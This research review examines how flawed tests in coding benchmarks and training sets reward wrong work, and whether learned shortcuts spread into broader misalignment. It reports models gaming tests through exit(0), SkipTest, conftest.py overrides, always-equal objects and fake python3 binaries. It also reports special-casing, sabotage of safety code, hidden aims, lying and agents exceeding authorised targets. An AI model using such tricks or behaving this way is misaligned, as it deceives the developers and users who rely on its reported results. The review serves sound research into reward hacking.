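The two words had such different effects because of what the model wrote along with them. The model added "Certainly" to otherwise normal working. The reward no longer depended on the answer, so the model stopped improving, but it kept most of its ability. With "python", it began writing imitation Python code with made-up output, and training reinforced this until the model could no longer do the arithmetic.

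A grader that passed fewer wrong answers at the start of training could still produce a worse model. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted answers close to the right one, then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer. Fewer wrong answers passed at first, but the trained model did worse, apparently because the one-sided range taught it to overestimate or underestimate.

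False negatives mostly delayed learning. When the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A model can adapt this way only if the grader accepts some correct answers.

All these artificial errors worked on every problem, whereas the gaps in software tests differ from task to task. A model can exploit many of these gaps only through a general habit, such as fixing just the example in the bug report. How much this matters depends on how often the model already behaves that way. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) found something similar with language models as graders. It looked at 12 runs in which the trained model exploited a loophole. How often the model produced each pattern, combined with how often the grader accepted it, correctly predicted the first loophole exploited in all 12 runs. The acceptance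 rate alone did so in only six.

### Better tests in Arctic-SWE

The most direct evidence on repairing real software comes from Arctic-SWE, whose audit found that 30 percent of training tasks accept a wrong patch. Liu and colleagues used these results in two comparisons. Both used the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B and scores from SWE-bench Verified.

In the first, they trained one copy on the 7,500 tasks that passed the audit, including those whose issues the audit had rewritten. They trained the other on 7,500 tasks, drawn from the same mix of source datasets, that had passed the fail-to-pass check but failed the audit.

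The second comparison used only tasks with loose tests. Liu and colleagues had the auditing agent strengthen the tests until they rejected the wrong patches that had passed, while leaving the issue, the gold patch and the code unchanged. The gold patch still had to pass. Each new check had to follow from the issue or the project's established public behaviour, not from how the gold patch was written. Without that rule, the agent could have made a loose test unfair by requiring, say, the gold patch's exact error message.

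For example, the test in the Pillow task never checked the inverted image, so a suitable new check would compare the image's pixels with the expected ones. The agent strengthened the tests for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks with loose tests. Liu and colleagues trained on 4,889 of these tasks twice, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones.

| | Passed the audit vs failed it | Strengthened tests vs original tests |
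|---|---|---|
| Tasks in each run | 7,500 | 4,889 |
| Same tasks in both runs | No | Yes |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 1.3 to 7.5 points higher at five checkpoints | Higher at every checkpoint compared |
| Training tasks mastered by step 250 | 35.3% vs 23.8% | 29.0% vs 40.9% |

With strengthened tests, the model scored 59.1 percent at step 200. With the original tests, it never exceeded 55.5 percent through step 350.

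The second comparison is more informative because the tasks are identical and only the tests differ, so any gap beyond chance must come from the tests. In the first comparison, the tasks that failed the audit may also have been harder, come from different projects or had vaguer issues, and any of these could affect what a model learns. The rejected tasks also had a mixture of faults, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the harm.

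The training software removed a task as "mastered" when all eight rollouts in a group had passed. The better data produced more mastery in the first comparison and less in the second. In the first, many of the rejected tasks had tests that fail correct fixes, which makes them hard to master. In the second, the original tests let the model "master" tasks with wrong fixes. A developer who judged a training set by how quickly the model mastered it would therefore have chosen the better data only in the first comparison.

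The removal rule may also have increased the benefit of better tests. Some of the difference could come from losing tasks early, after eight wrong fixes had passed, rather than from reinforcing wrong code. The gap might be smaller with training software that keeps mastered tasks.

Both comparisons also use more extreme data than most developers would. One run used only tasks that had failed the audit, and another used only tasks with loose tests. Ordinary training sets mix good and bad tasks, so repairing the bad ones would probably help less.

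In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team tested a filter on a more ordinary mixture of tasks. The team used its quality judge to remove SWE-Universe tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions, then trained a Qwen-Turbo model on the rest. The model scored higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than one trained without the filter, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

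This result supports the first Arctic-SWE comparison more than the second. The filter changes which tasks the model sees and mainly targets those that penalize correct work, so the result provides little evidence about wrong patches that pass. An unchanged score on SWE-bench Verified is also hard to interpret, because the team had found with its behaviour monitor that Qwen-Turbo could get many of its passes there through shortcuts.

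### Good results from unrepaired tasks

Arctic-SWE also shows how much a model can learn from flawed tasks. Liu and colleagues trained the same four-billion-parameter model on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks with their original issues and tests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4 to 62.0 percent, although they later found loose tests in about 28 percent of the R2E-Gym tasks they audited.

Training on the 7,500 audited tasks raised the score by 17.6 points to 65.0 percent, compared with a gain of 14.6 points from the unrepaired tasks. Both models scored 38.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro. On its revised version, the model trained on unrepaired tasks scored slightly higher, at 60.5 percent to 59.7. The model trained on audited tasks scored higher on the Python part of the revised benchmark, at 68.1 percent to 64.8. All the training tasks were in Python, so one would expect an effect there. But the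 two runs also differed in their settings and in the number of tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the audit.

The training software had larger effects than the tests did. Snowflake reports that adding a penalty for long answers cut one run's score from 60.0 to 20.3 percent within 100 updates. A developer with a poorly tuned training system would probably gain more by fixing it before the tests. Such effects also make it hard to judge test quality by comparing models from different laboratories.

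### The MBPP experiment

In the first version of his audit, Rajan called for an experiment that would train models on repaired and unrepaired tasks with the same amount of computing. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran such an experiment with MBPP and found almost no effect on ability. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main question and the criterion for answering it before seeing the results.

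Zhang trained ten copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps each, all on the same 250 exercises. For five of them, the rewards came from MBPP's original tests, about three per exercise. For the other five, the rewards came from an extended set called MBPP+, which has about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang then tested all ten models on 292 other exercises, using the extended tests.

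The models trained with the extended tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.42 points lower to 0.74 points higher. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points was acceptable, and the result is well within that limit. The average loss for two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, was also within the limit.

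The original tests did reward wrong programs. Zhang had the untrained model attempt each of the 250 exercises 16 times, and on 77 of them some programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. During training, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs on those 77 exercises failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the others. Models trained on the original tests earned 8.4 points more training reward but showed no measurable corresponding gain in ability.

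Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives from the main experiment and classified only 47.6 percent as wrong code. Others failed because an extended test was mistaken, used an invalid input or ran out of time. The experiment therefore compared a loose grader with a stricter but still imperfect one, which could understate the benefit of accurate tests.

Zhang also checked whether the models were learning to exploit the tests. The share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow, even when training continued to 800 steps. The exercise that produced the most wrong programs had 55, all different, so the models had not settled on one trick. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Training seems to have rewarded existing errors without making them more common, which is close to the case where *f* stays fixed.

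Weaker evidence suggests harm on some exercises. The original tests for 47 of the held-out MBPP exercises accepted programs that the extended tests rejected. Models trained with the extended tests did 1.6 points better on these exercises and no better on the other 81. However, Zhang did this analysis after seeing the data, five exercises account for most of the difference, and it doesn't clearly appear in the other two model families.

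### Explaining the different results

The number of training steps explains little by itself. Better tests had produced a clear lead in Arctic-SWE by step 200, while the MBPP experiment found almost no effect after 400. The two experiments differ more in how much the models learned. In the MBPP experiment, both groups improved by only about 2 points, so there was little improvement for bad rewards to reduce.

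The results are compatible when the losses are measured as a share of that improvement. Zhang's data are consistent with a loss of up to 0.75 points, more than a third of what the models gained. In Arctic-SWE, the model trained with strengthened tests had gained about 12 points by step 200, while the one trained with the original tests gained at most 8, about a third less. The best estimate from MBPP is much smaller, around a tenth of the gain, but the experiment can't rule out a proportional effect as large as Arctic-SWE's.

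The share of flawed tasks is another likely reason. About 31 percent of the MBPP training exercises had loose tests by Zhang's measure, while all the tasks in Arctic-SWE's second comparison had them. The R2E-Gym run fits this explanation. Perhaps 28 percent of its tasks had loose tests, and it reached 62.0 percent, while the run with loose tests in every task peaked at 55.5 percent. Those two runs used different tasks and settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

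Longer tasks probably give a model more opportunity to learn bad habits. An MBPP answer is one short function, and a wrong answer usually comes from misunderstanding that exercise, which won't help the model pass the next one. A software agent in Arctic-SWE may take up to 100 turns and can fix a bug only partly, handle only the reported case or break a feature that no test covers. These habits could earn reward across many projects. The mastery figures show that the original tests passed more work than the strengthened ones, but they don't measure whether the model submitted more wrong fixes as training went on. Measuring that would require grading patches from the whole run with both sets of tests.

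Chance could also account for part of Arctic-SWE's result. Liu and colleagues say most of their comparisons use a single run per condition. A lead at every checkpoint adds less evidence than it seems to, because the checkpoints come from the same two runs and one lucky run can stay ahead throughout.

Plesner and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Their four Qwen3 8B runs with correct rewards and different random seeds had final scores with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If Arctic-SWE's runs vary as much, the difference between two runs with the same setup would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. A lead of 1.3 points, the smallest in the first comparison, could then easily be chance. The 3.6-point gap between 59.1 and 55.5 percent would be less likely to be chance, but one more pair of runs could still change the estimated gap considerably.

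## 2025 and 2026, whether learned shortcuts spread to other behaviour

The experiments on flawed rewards described so far mostly tested models on the kind of task they had trained on, but a rewarded shortcut could also change what a model does elsewhere. For example, a model might earn the reward on a badly graded task by ending its program before the tests run. If it then tries similar tricks on unrelated tasks, it has learned a general habit and may give a customer a program that only appears to work.

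The worry is that a flawed task rewards a shortcut, the shortcut becomes a general habit, and the habit shows up in deployed models. Experiments support the first step well. They also show that a shortcut can become a general habit, but mostly when researchers opened the loophole on purpose or told the model about it. The evidence for the last step is mainly what developers report about their own models.

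### Shortcuts in OpenAI's coding environments

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it acts, as it trained on programming tasks with unit tests. The model could edit the test files as well as the program. It first learned to rewrite grading scripts and override the functions that verified its work, according to *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

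Two shortcuts worked across the training environments. The model's code could call `exit(0)`, which ended the program before all the tests had run and reported success. It could also raise a `SkipTest` exception, which made the testing software skip the tests. The model's use of both grew quickly until OpenAI fixed the environments.

Both were possible because the agent's code ran alongside the grader, a weakness BenchJack later found in several public benchmarks. But the study used OpenAI's own environments, so it doesn't show that the weakness came from a benchmark.

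### Anthropic's experiment

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic looked for effects outside coding. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want, such as deception or sabotage. It is "emergent" when it results from training on something narrower.

They began with a pretrained model, which had learned from general text but had not yet been trained as an assistant, and told it about three hacks:

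- The program returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison in the tests succeeds.
- The program exits with a success code before the tests check anything.
- The model adds a file named `conftest.py`, which the testing software loads automatically, and uses it to change failures into passes.

MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model about these hacks either through synthetic documents, such as articles and blog posts, before reinforcement learning, or by describing them in the training prompt. They trained the model on coding environments from Anthropic's model development, chosen because the hacks worked there. The model learned to use the hacks in nearly every attempt.

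The researchers tested the model with six sets of questions and scenarios unrelated to passing tests, and misaligned answers became more common at the point in training when it learned to hack. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers included private reasoning about hiding harmful aims. They also had it work on the code of a safety research project, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts, though training had not rewarded this or the other misaligned behaviour.

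Stopping the model from hacking kept the learned shortcuts from spreading to other behaviour. Safety training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats, but it stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training reduced that misalignment.

The third change, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99 percent of attempts, but misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. The code it wrote and the rewards it earned were much the same, so the spread to other behaviour seems to depend on whether hacking breaks a rule.

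That matters for training on benchmark-derived tasks, where most rewarded errors are less blatant. Rajan judged that 2 to 7 percent of the passing patches in three training sets were wrong, and many of those look like mistakes rather than cheating. A model that gets the reward for repairing half a bug hasn't broken a rule, so there is less reason to expect it to start sabotaging research. Copying a fix from the repository's history is closer to what MacDiarmid and colleagues studied, especially if the prompt forbids it.

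The experiment used realistic environments in an unrealistic way. Ordinary training sets mix hackable tasks with sound ones, and developers don't normally explain the loopholes to the model. The results therefore show that rewarded hacks can cause serious misbehaviour elsewhere, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Replications with open models

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They took their problems from CodeContests, the AlphaCode benchmark, and made the graders vulnerable to the same three hacks.

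All four models learned to hack in most runs where the prompt described the hacks. When only synthetic documents described them, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misbehaviour varied between tests. In one scenario, the model works for a trading firm that will expand the model's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The Olmo models trained with documents invented a violation in 15 to 65 percent of trials. On two sets of general questions, the same models gave misaligned answers at most 7.5 percent of the time. Golechha and colleagues dropped two of Anthropic's six tests and made the grading stricter, because the original judge sometimes counted confused answers as malicious. Their rates are therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

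In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect more clearly with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They took 103 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, another public benchmark, and changed the tests to expect wrong answers. The prompt described ways to cheat. After 24 training steps, the runs that had learned to hack did so almost every time. Misalignment scores had risen along with the hacking in those runs, but not in the runs that never learned to hack.

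Jose and Stastny also trained the model on a version of the environment with the loopholes closed, and the model's behaviour stayed close to the original. This control shows that reinforcement learning on these problems was not enough to cause the misalignment.

The two replications got different results for inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny found that it kept misalignment near the level of models that never hacked. In the Institute's runs, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts on two of the tests. Jose and Stastny's evidence is stronger, because they had five runs per condition, while the Institute had single runs of a seven-billion-parameter model. Even so, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until something in the prompt resembles the training context, and a coding agent meets such prompts all the time.

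Some models become frequent reward hackers without becoming broadly misaligned. GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 learned to hack in a varied set of coding environments, without documents or prompts explaining the hacks, and showed almost no change on tests of broader misalignment. Their hacking carried over to some new tasks, mainly those similar to the training tasks. Learning hacks without explanations is closer to how a model would encounter flawed tasks in ordinary training, which suggests that such training is more likely to produce habitual cheating on graded work than broad misalignment.

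Anthropic has since reported a more severe case. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus, a model they trained to reward hack. As in the 2025 experiment, the reward hacking was intended. Hacker-Opus also carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which the checkpoint they started from never did, so they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind the attacks.

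### A few bad examples in Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues used an arithmetic puzzle to study how the habit starts. The model must combine all the numbers it is given to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, it can write 3 × 7 + 5. One file holds the puzzle and the answer, and another holds the test. The model can edit both files, so it can also change the target to 15 and write 3 + 5 + 7, or make the test accept any answer. The researchers keep the original puzzle, so they can tell exactly which passing answers don't solve it.

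Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, though nobody had asked it to. They trained smaller models to imitate the solutions, then used reinforcement learning with the same weak test.

Only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning without the imitation stage, but several others did after going through it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B started reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero and ended up hacking in more than 96 percent of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack, so the outcome also depends on the model.

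Yang and colleagues selected SWE-smith's imitation data by the same rule, and the attempts they kept included the patch with stored answers for the tests' random seeds. Countdown-Code suggests a few such examples can matter if reinforcement learning follows.

Khalifa and colleagues then tested for spread on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, letting the models see up to three tests per problem. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, they had another language model flag those written only to match the tests, for instance by returning a stored answer. The flagged share rose from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3 percent after imitation and 17 percent after reinforcement learning.

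Qwen2.5-7B had learned to disable the test in the puzzles, but on HumanEval the models wrote the expected outputs into their code, so they had apparently learned something more general than one trick. When the researchers penalised hacks during training on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate on HumanEval fell from 38 to 15 percent, which is further evidence that the rewarded hacks caused the change.

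Removing the hacked examples before imitation training worked better. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles properly, the best result of any method tried. This filtering depends on recognising hacks reliably, which is easy for arithmetic but much harder for software repair.

Countdown-Code shows cheating spreading from one kind of test-graded problem to another, since HumanEval is still a coding benchmark. It did not test for deception or sabotage. The agent in its experiments could also rewrite the grader, which a well-built repair task prevents.

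### Ordinary training on SWE-smith

The most relevant comparison is in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which trained two models by reinforcement learning on SWE-smith without adding any loopholes. Both models had already been trained to follow a set character, one through assigned rules and the other through rules together with the values behind them. For comparison, the paper also trained other copies on tasks that deliberately rewarded hacking.

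ImpossibleBench measured the result. It takes problems from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and changes their tests to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by departing from what it was asked to do. After ordinary SWE-smith training, both models cheated less on the SWE-bench version than before. On the LiveCodeBench version, the rates were:

| Model | After SWE-smith training | After training that rewarded hacking |
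|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% |
| Rules with values | 6.4% | 13% |

The first model's rate was 0.5 percent both before and after training, while the second model's rate rose. Neither model cheated often after training on SWE-smith, even though its tests accept some wrong patches. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that training on flawed tests makes a model cheat often.

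Other measures did get somewhat worse. On School of Reward Hacks, a set of tasks with easily gamed grading, the first model's rate rose from 23 to 30 percent. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, lying rose from 18.6 to 25.2 percent in one model and from 18.2 to 22.7 percent in the other.

It is unclear whether SWE-smith's weak tests contributed to these increases, because no matching run used better tests. Narrow training on code might weaken a model's earlier honesty training even if every reward were correct. Liu and colleagues' experiment with original and strengthened tests had the right design to separate these two explanations, but it compared scores for fixing bugs. Evaluating both of its models on benchmarks like MASK and ImpossibleBench would address the question directly.

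### Shortcuts in released models

Outside researchers can't usually see how a commercial model was trained, but they can compare open models before and after reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four such pairs, including DeepSeek V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek trained from it. The paper used eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a salesperson could meet a quota by recording an invalid sale.

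The trained model exploited the settings more often in all four pairs, a relative increase of 32 to 170 percent. The increase averaged 301 percent in the three coding settings and 43 percent in the other five. These models had trained largely on mathematics and code, so the difference is consistent with the idea that learned behaviour carries over best to similar tasks. But the study did not compare flawed rewards with accurate ones, so it shows only an effect of this kind of training as a whole.

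Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased tests, writing code that handled only the tested inputs. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Anthropic attributed this at least partly to rewards for the same behaviour during reinforcement learning. That explanation links a shortcut rewarded in training to the behaviour of a deployed model, but it is the developer's own and does not cover whether the training tasks came from public benchmarks.

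Later Claude models still take shortcuts. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company gave models coding problems with no honest solution:

| Model | No instruction about hacking | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

These rates apply to problems designed to tempt a model, so they say little about how often users encounter hacks in everyday work.

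A few reports connect training and evaluation for one shortcut, finding the reference fix. Zhang and colleagues at Huawei saw it in both their software training runs and their SWE-bench Verified evaluations. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a Xiaomi model, reports a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments and describes leaked fixes as a recurring problem in repair tasks. Neither report compares models trained with and without the leaks to see whether the leaks caused the behaviour in evaluation.

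In 2025 the SWE-bench maintainers remarked that only recent models seemed to use the history leak, which is weaker evidence still. The remark fits the idea that those models had trained on leaky repositories, but that is a conjecture. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) also attributes such behaviour to training, after finding that nearly all the leading models it observed searched for answers that had been removed, but it does not test this by training a model. Poolside's and Cursor's findings on retrieved fixes leave open whether training was the cause.

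### Capability, instructions and reading

More capable models may be better at finding shortcuts. An agent that doesn't know how Git stores old commits can't search them, whatever its training rewarded. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that, before reinforcement learning, some of their models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them. Part of the increase they measured may therefore come from greater ability.

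More capable models don't always cheat more. Claude Mythos Preview is more capable than Opus 4.6 but hacked less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and the stronger GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed the test in response to the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. No known source links that attack to training on benchmark-derived tasks.

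Unclear instructions explain some apparent cheating. If a test contradicts the task description, an agent has to choose between them, and a programmer might reasonably treat the test as the more exact statement of what the customer wants. Many prompts also don't forbid shortcuts such as searching the project's history for the fix.

Explicit prohibitions distinguish these cases from a persistent habit. In the figures above, a prohibition nearly halved Mythos Preview's hacking rate, to 20 percent, so many of its hacks probably depended on the missing instruction, but the rest did not. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found that prohibiting the exploits, or allowing models to give up, greatly reduced them but did not eliminate them.

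The prompt can also affect whether a learned habit appears. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports on models fine-tuned to exploit some kinds of faulty grader and then tested on other kinds. After fine-tuning, Qwen models exploited the new kinds more often only when prompted to hack, while GPT-OSS models did so with or without such a prompt. A test with a neutral prompt could therefore miss what the Qwen models had learned.

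Models might also learn to reward hack from text about it. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack but contained no examples of it. Some documents made the models hack more afterwards, and others made them hack less. The results were preliminary, but public discussion of reward hacking has grown since 2024, and much of it probably ends up in training data. A newer model could therefore cheat more than an older one even if both had trained on the same tasks with the same graders.

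## 2026, repairing benchmarks and repairing training sets

SWE-bench Verified was itself a repaired benchmark, whose 500 tasks OpenAI had selected in 2024 to get rid of unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each. At least 59.4 percent of them, about 82 tasks, had faults that the 2024 selection had missed. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features that the description left out. Another 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

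Because the sample contained only tasks that a model had struggled with, the rate doesn't apply to the other 362. But 82 tasks are 16 percent of the benchmark, so an agent that solved every task fairly would probably have scored around 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent.

An agent can get past that ceiling by remembering the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, Django's tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that isn't explicitly specified in the issue. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

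OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could know only from training. All three reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini did this for one Django bug when given only the task's identifier.

The models may have learned these fixes from public code, so this isn't evidence that anyone used SWE-bench tasks in reinforcement learning. But memorized fixes make unfair tests harder to notice, because a task can have a respectable pass rate even when models pass it only by remembering the fix. A developer who removes only the tasks a model never solves would keep such a task, and training on it would reward the model for remembering.

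### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of these tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In the first review, agents that could access the repository and run its tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and the engineers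 found 249 (34.1 percent).

The faults were of four kinds:

- Strict tests require details that the instructions never mention.
- Incomplete instructions leave out behaviour that the tests check and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- Tests with low coverage accept incomplete solutions.
- Misleading instructions point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject.

One misleading task is to write a function that prints a table of contents. The instructions specify the output down to each space, and their example line begins with one space. The hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

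Only the low-coverage tests reward wrong work, and the two reviews disagreed most about these. Engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents chose it in 4.1 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because the reviewers saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tests that check too little let wrong work pass.

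According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, a professional engineer had already reviewed each of these tasks, clarifying the description, removing ambiguous tests and confirming that the problem was solvable.

### Rebuilding the benchmark

Scale AI, which had created SWE-Bench Pro, released a repaired version with Reflection AI in October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

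Dan and colleagues repaired the tasks in three rounds. They first fixed 40 task images, some of which contained test files from the original fix. An automated audit then flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised these so that the instructions covered what the tests checked. The last round used two model-based audits. In the first, an agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch, without running any code. In the second, four agent setups attempted every task, and a model decided whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. The second audit found 39 tasks that the first had missed, because some faults show up only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

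The two audits flagged 200 tasks between them, coincidentally the same number as OpenAI's agents did. A team of 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags and rejected those on 45 tasks. Their rule was that the instructions must state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but must not reveal how the gold patch produces it.

When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve the task from the new text. Dan and colleagues kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In one task, an agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The tests expected "Sample", but agents had reasonably reported "Sample.app". No setup had solved the task before an engineer edited the instructions to say that the suffix should be removed. All five systems that Dan and colleagues then tried solved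 it.

| Fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| The tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions give away the tests or solution | 18 | 4 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total of 480 repaired or discarded tasks overstates how many were seriously unfair. For 223 of them, only the grading files changed, often to run just the relevant tests instead of a project's whole suite. These changes still matter, because running the whole suite had caused crashes and timeouts that failed correct patches.

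Dan and colleagues also changed where grading happens. The old software ran the tests in the sandbox the agent had used, as Hugging Face's TRL does by default in training. So an agent could leave the project's code untouched, replace the `python3` program with one that prints "PASSED", and get full marks. The new software copies only the agent's patch into a fresh container and runs the tests there. In practice, a few agents that couldn't download a software package they needed forged one outside their patch, and their work passed in the old sandbox but failed in the fresh container.

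Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of the repaired tasks. Most failures by the strongest systems therefore seem to have come from flaws in the tasks, as OpenAI had suspected.

### Wrong patches that the repaired tests accept

Rajan attacked a sample of 100 V2 tasks soon after the release. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to pass each task with a wrong patch, once with only the information a normal agent gets and once with the hidden tests visible. Rajan counted an attack as successful only if the patch passed the benchmark's tests and failed an additional test that the gold patch passed. By this standard, 23 of the 100 tasks were hackable.

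In one task, the program is supposed to rewrite search queries, and the attacker submitted a table of the 16 queries used in the tests. In another, a security option is supposed to reject untrusted arguments, and the attacker submitted a version that rejects only the two used in the tests.

The people who repaired the benchmark had found weak tests in 34 of 731 tasks, about 5 percent, and had discarded all but one of those tasks. Rajan's attacker then found weak tests in 23 percent of a sample of the remaining tasks. Most of this gap arose because the repair process never included submitting a wrong patch to see whether the tests would reject it. One audit consisted of reading the tests without running anything, the other consisted of examining failures, and the blind solutions showed only that correct work passes.

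Engineers also wrote almost no new tests. They preferred to discard tasks whose tests were too weak, such as a caching task that a function could pass without storing anything. Keeping the tests fixed makes sense for a benchmark, since changing them changes what a score means. A training set has no old scores to stay comparable with, so its builders have less reason to discard these tasks.

The 23 percent is a minimum for this attacker, which had only one try in each setting. Another 35 tasks accepted a patch that Rajan's checks could not identify as correct or incorrect. But the figure doesn't mean that a large share of ordinary V2 passes are wrong. On the DeepSWE benchmark, Rajan's attacks succeeded far more often than ordinary passing patches turned out to be wrong. Tasks of this quality may be good enough for comparing models, but a training run would search them for flaws much more extensively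 than a single evaluation does.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench's developers repaired their benchmark in May 2026, five months before SWE-Bench Pro V2 came out. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how they found faults in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. One agent gathers evidence from the task's files, old trajectories and user complaints. A second classifies the fault and proposes a repair, and a third challenges the proposal. The software also runs the reference solution, and a human maintainer decides whether to accept the change.

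In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and tests disagreed. One task, for example, failed any agent that altered a database file by a single byte, although the instructions didn't forbid it, and the repair added the rule to the instructions. In 8 tasks, the environment had too little memory, time or disk space for a correct solution to finish reliably. The remaining category, with 12 cases, was drift, in which a task depends on a package or website that changes after release. (A task can have more than one fault.)

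Drift would be a particular nuisance in training. A task can be sound when its builder tests it, yet correct work can start failing a few months later even if nobody changes the grader. But drift is easy to detect because it also breaks the reference solution. Rerunning that solution before each training run would expose these tasks without a model or reviewer.

Buchanan and colleagues retested 19 agents after the repairs. Most scored higher, by up to 12 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed. Five tasks accounted for more than 60 percent of the change in scores. Agents had passed these tasks at most 15 percent of the time before the repairs and more than half the time afterwards.

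In an earlier version of *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Ré estimated how much good work the old tests had rejected. Of the tokens that agents used in failed attempts at the 28 tasks, 28.8 percent went to work that version 2.1 shows to be solvable. Training with GRPO would have made a model less likely to produce much of that text.

The time limit also affects scores. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with one agent program than with another, and most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues extended the limit. A developer who trains with the standard limit therefore rewards speed as well as correctness. The developer may want that, but a zero for a slow attempt doesn't show whether the approach was right.

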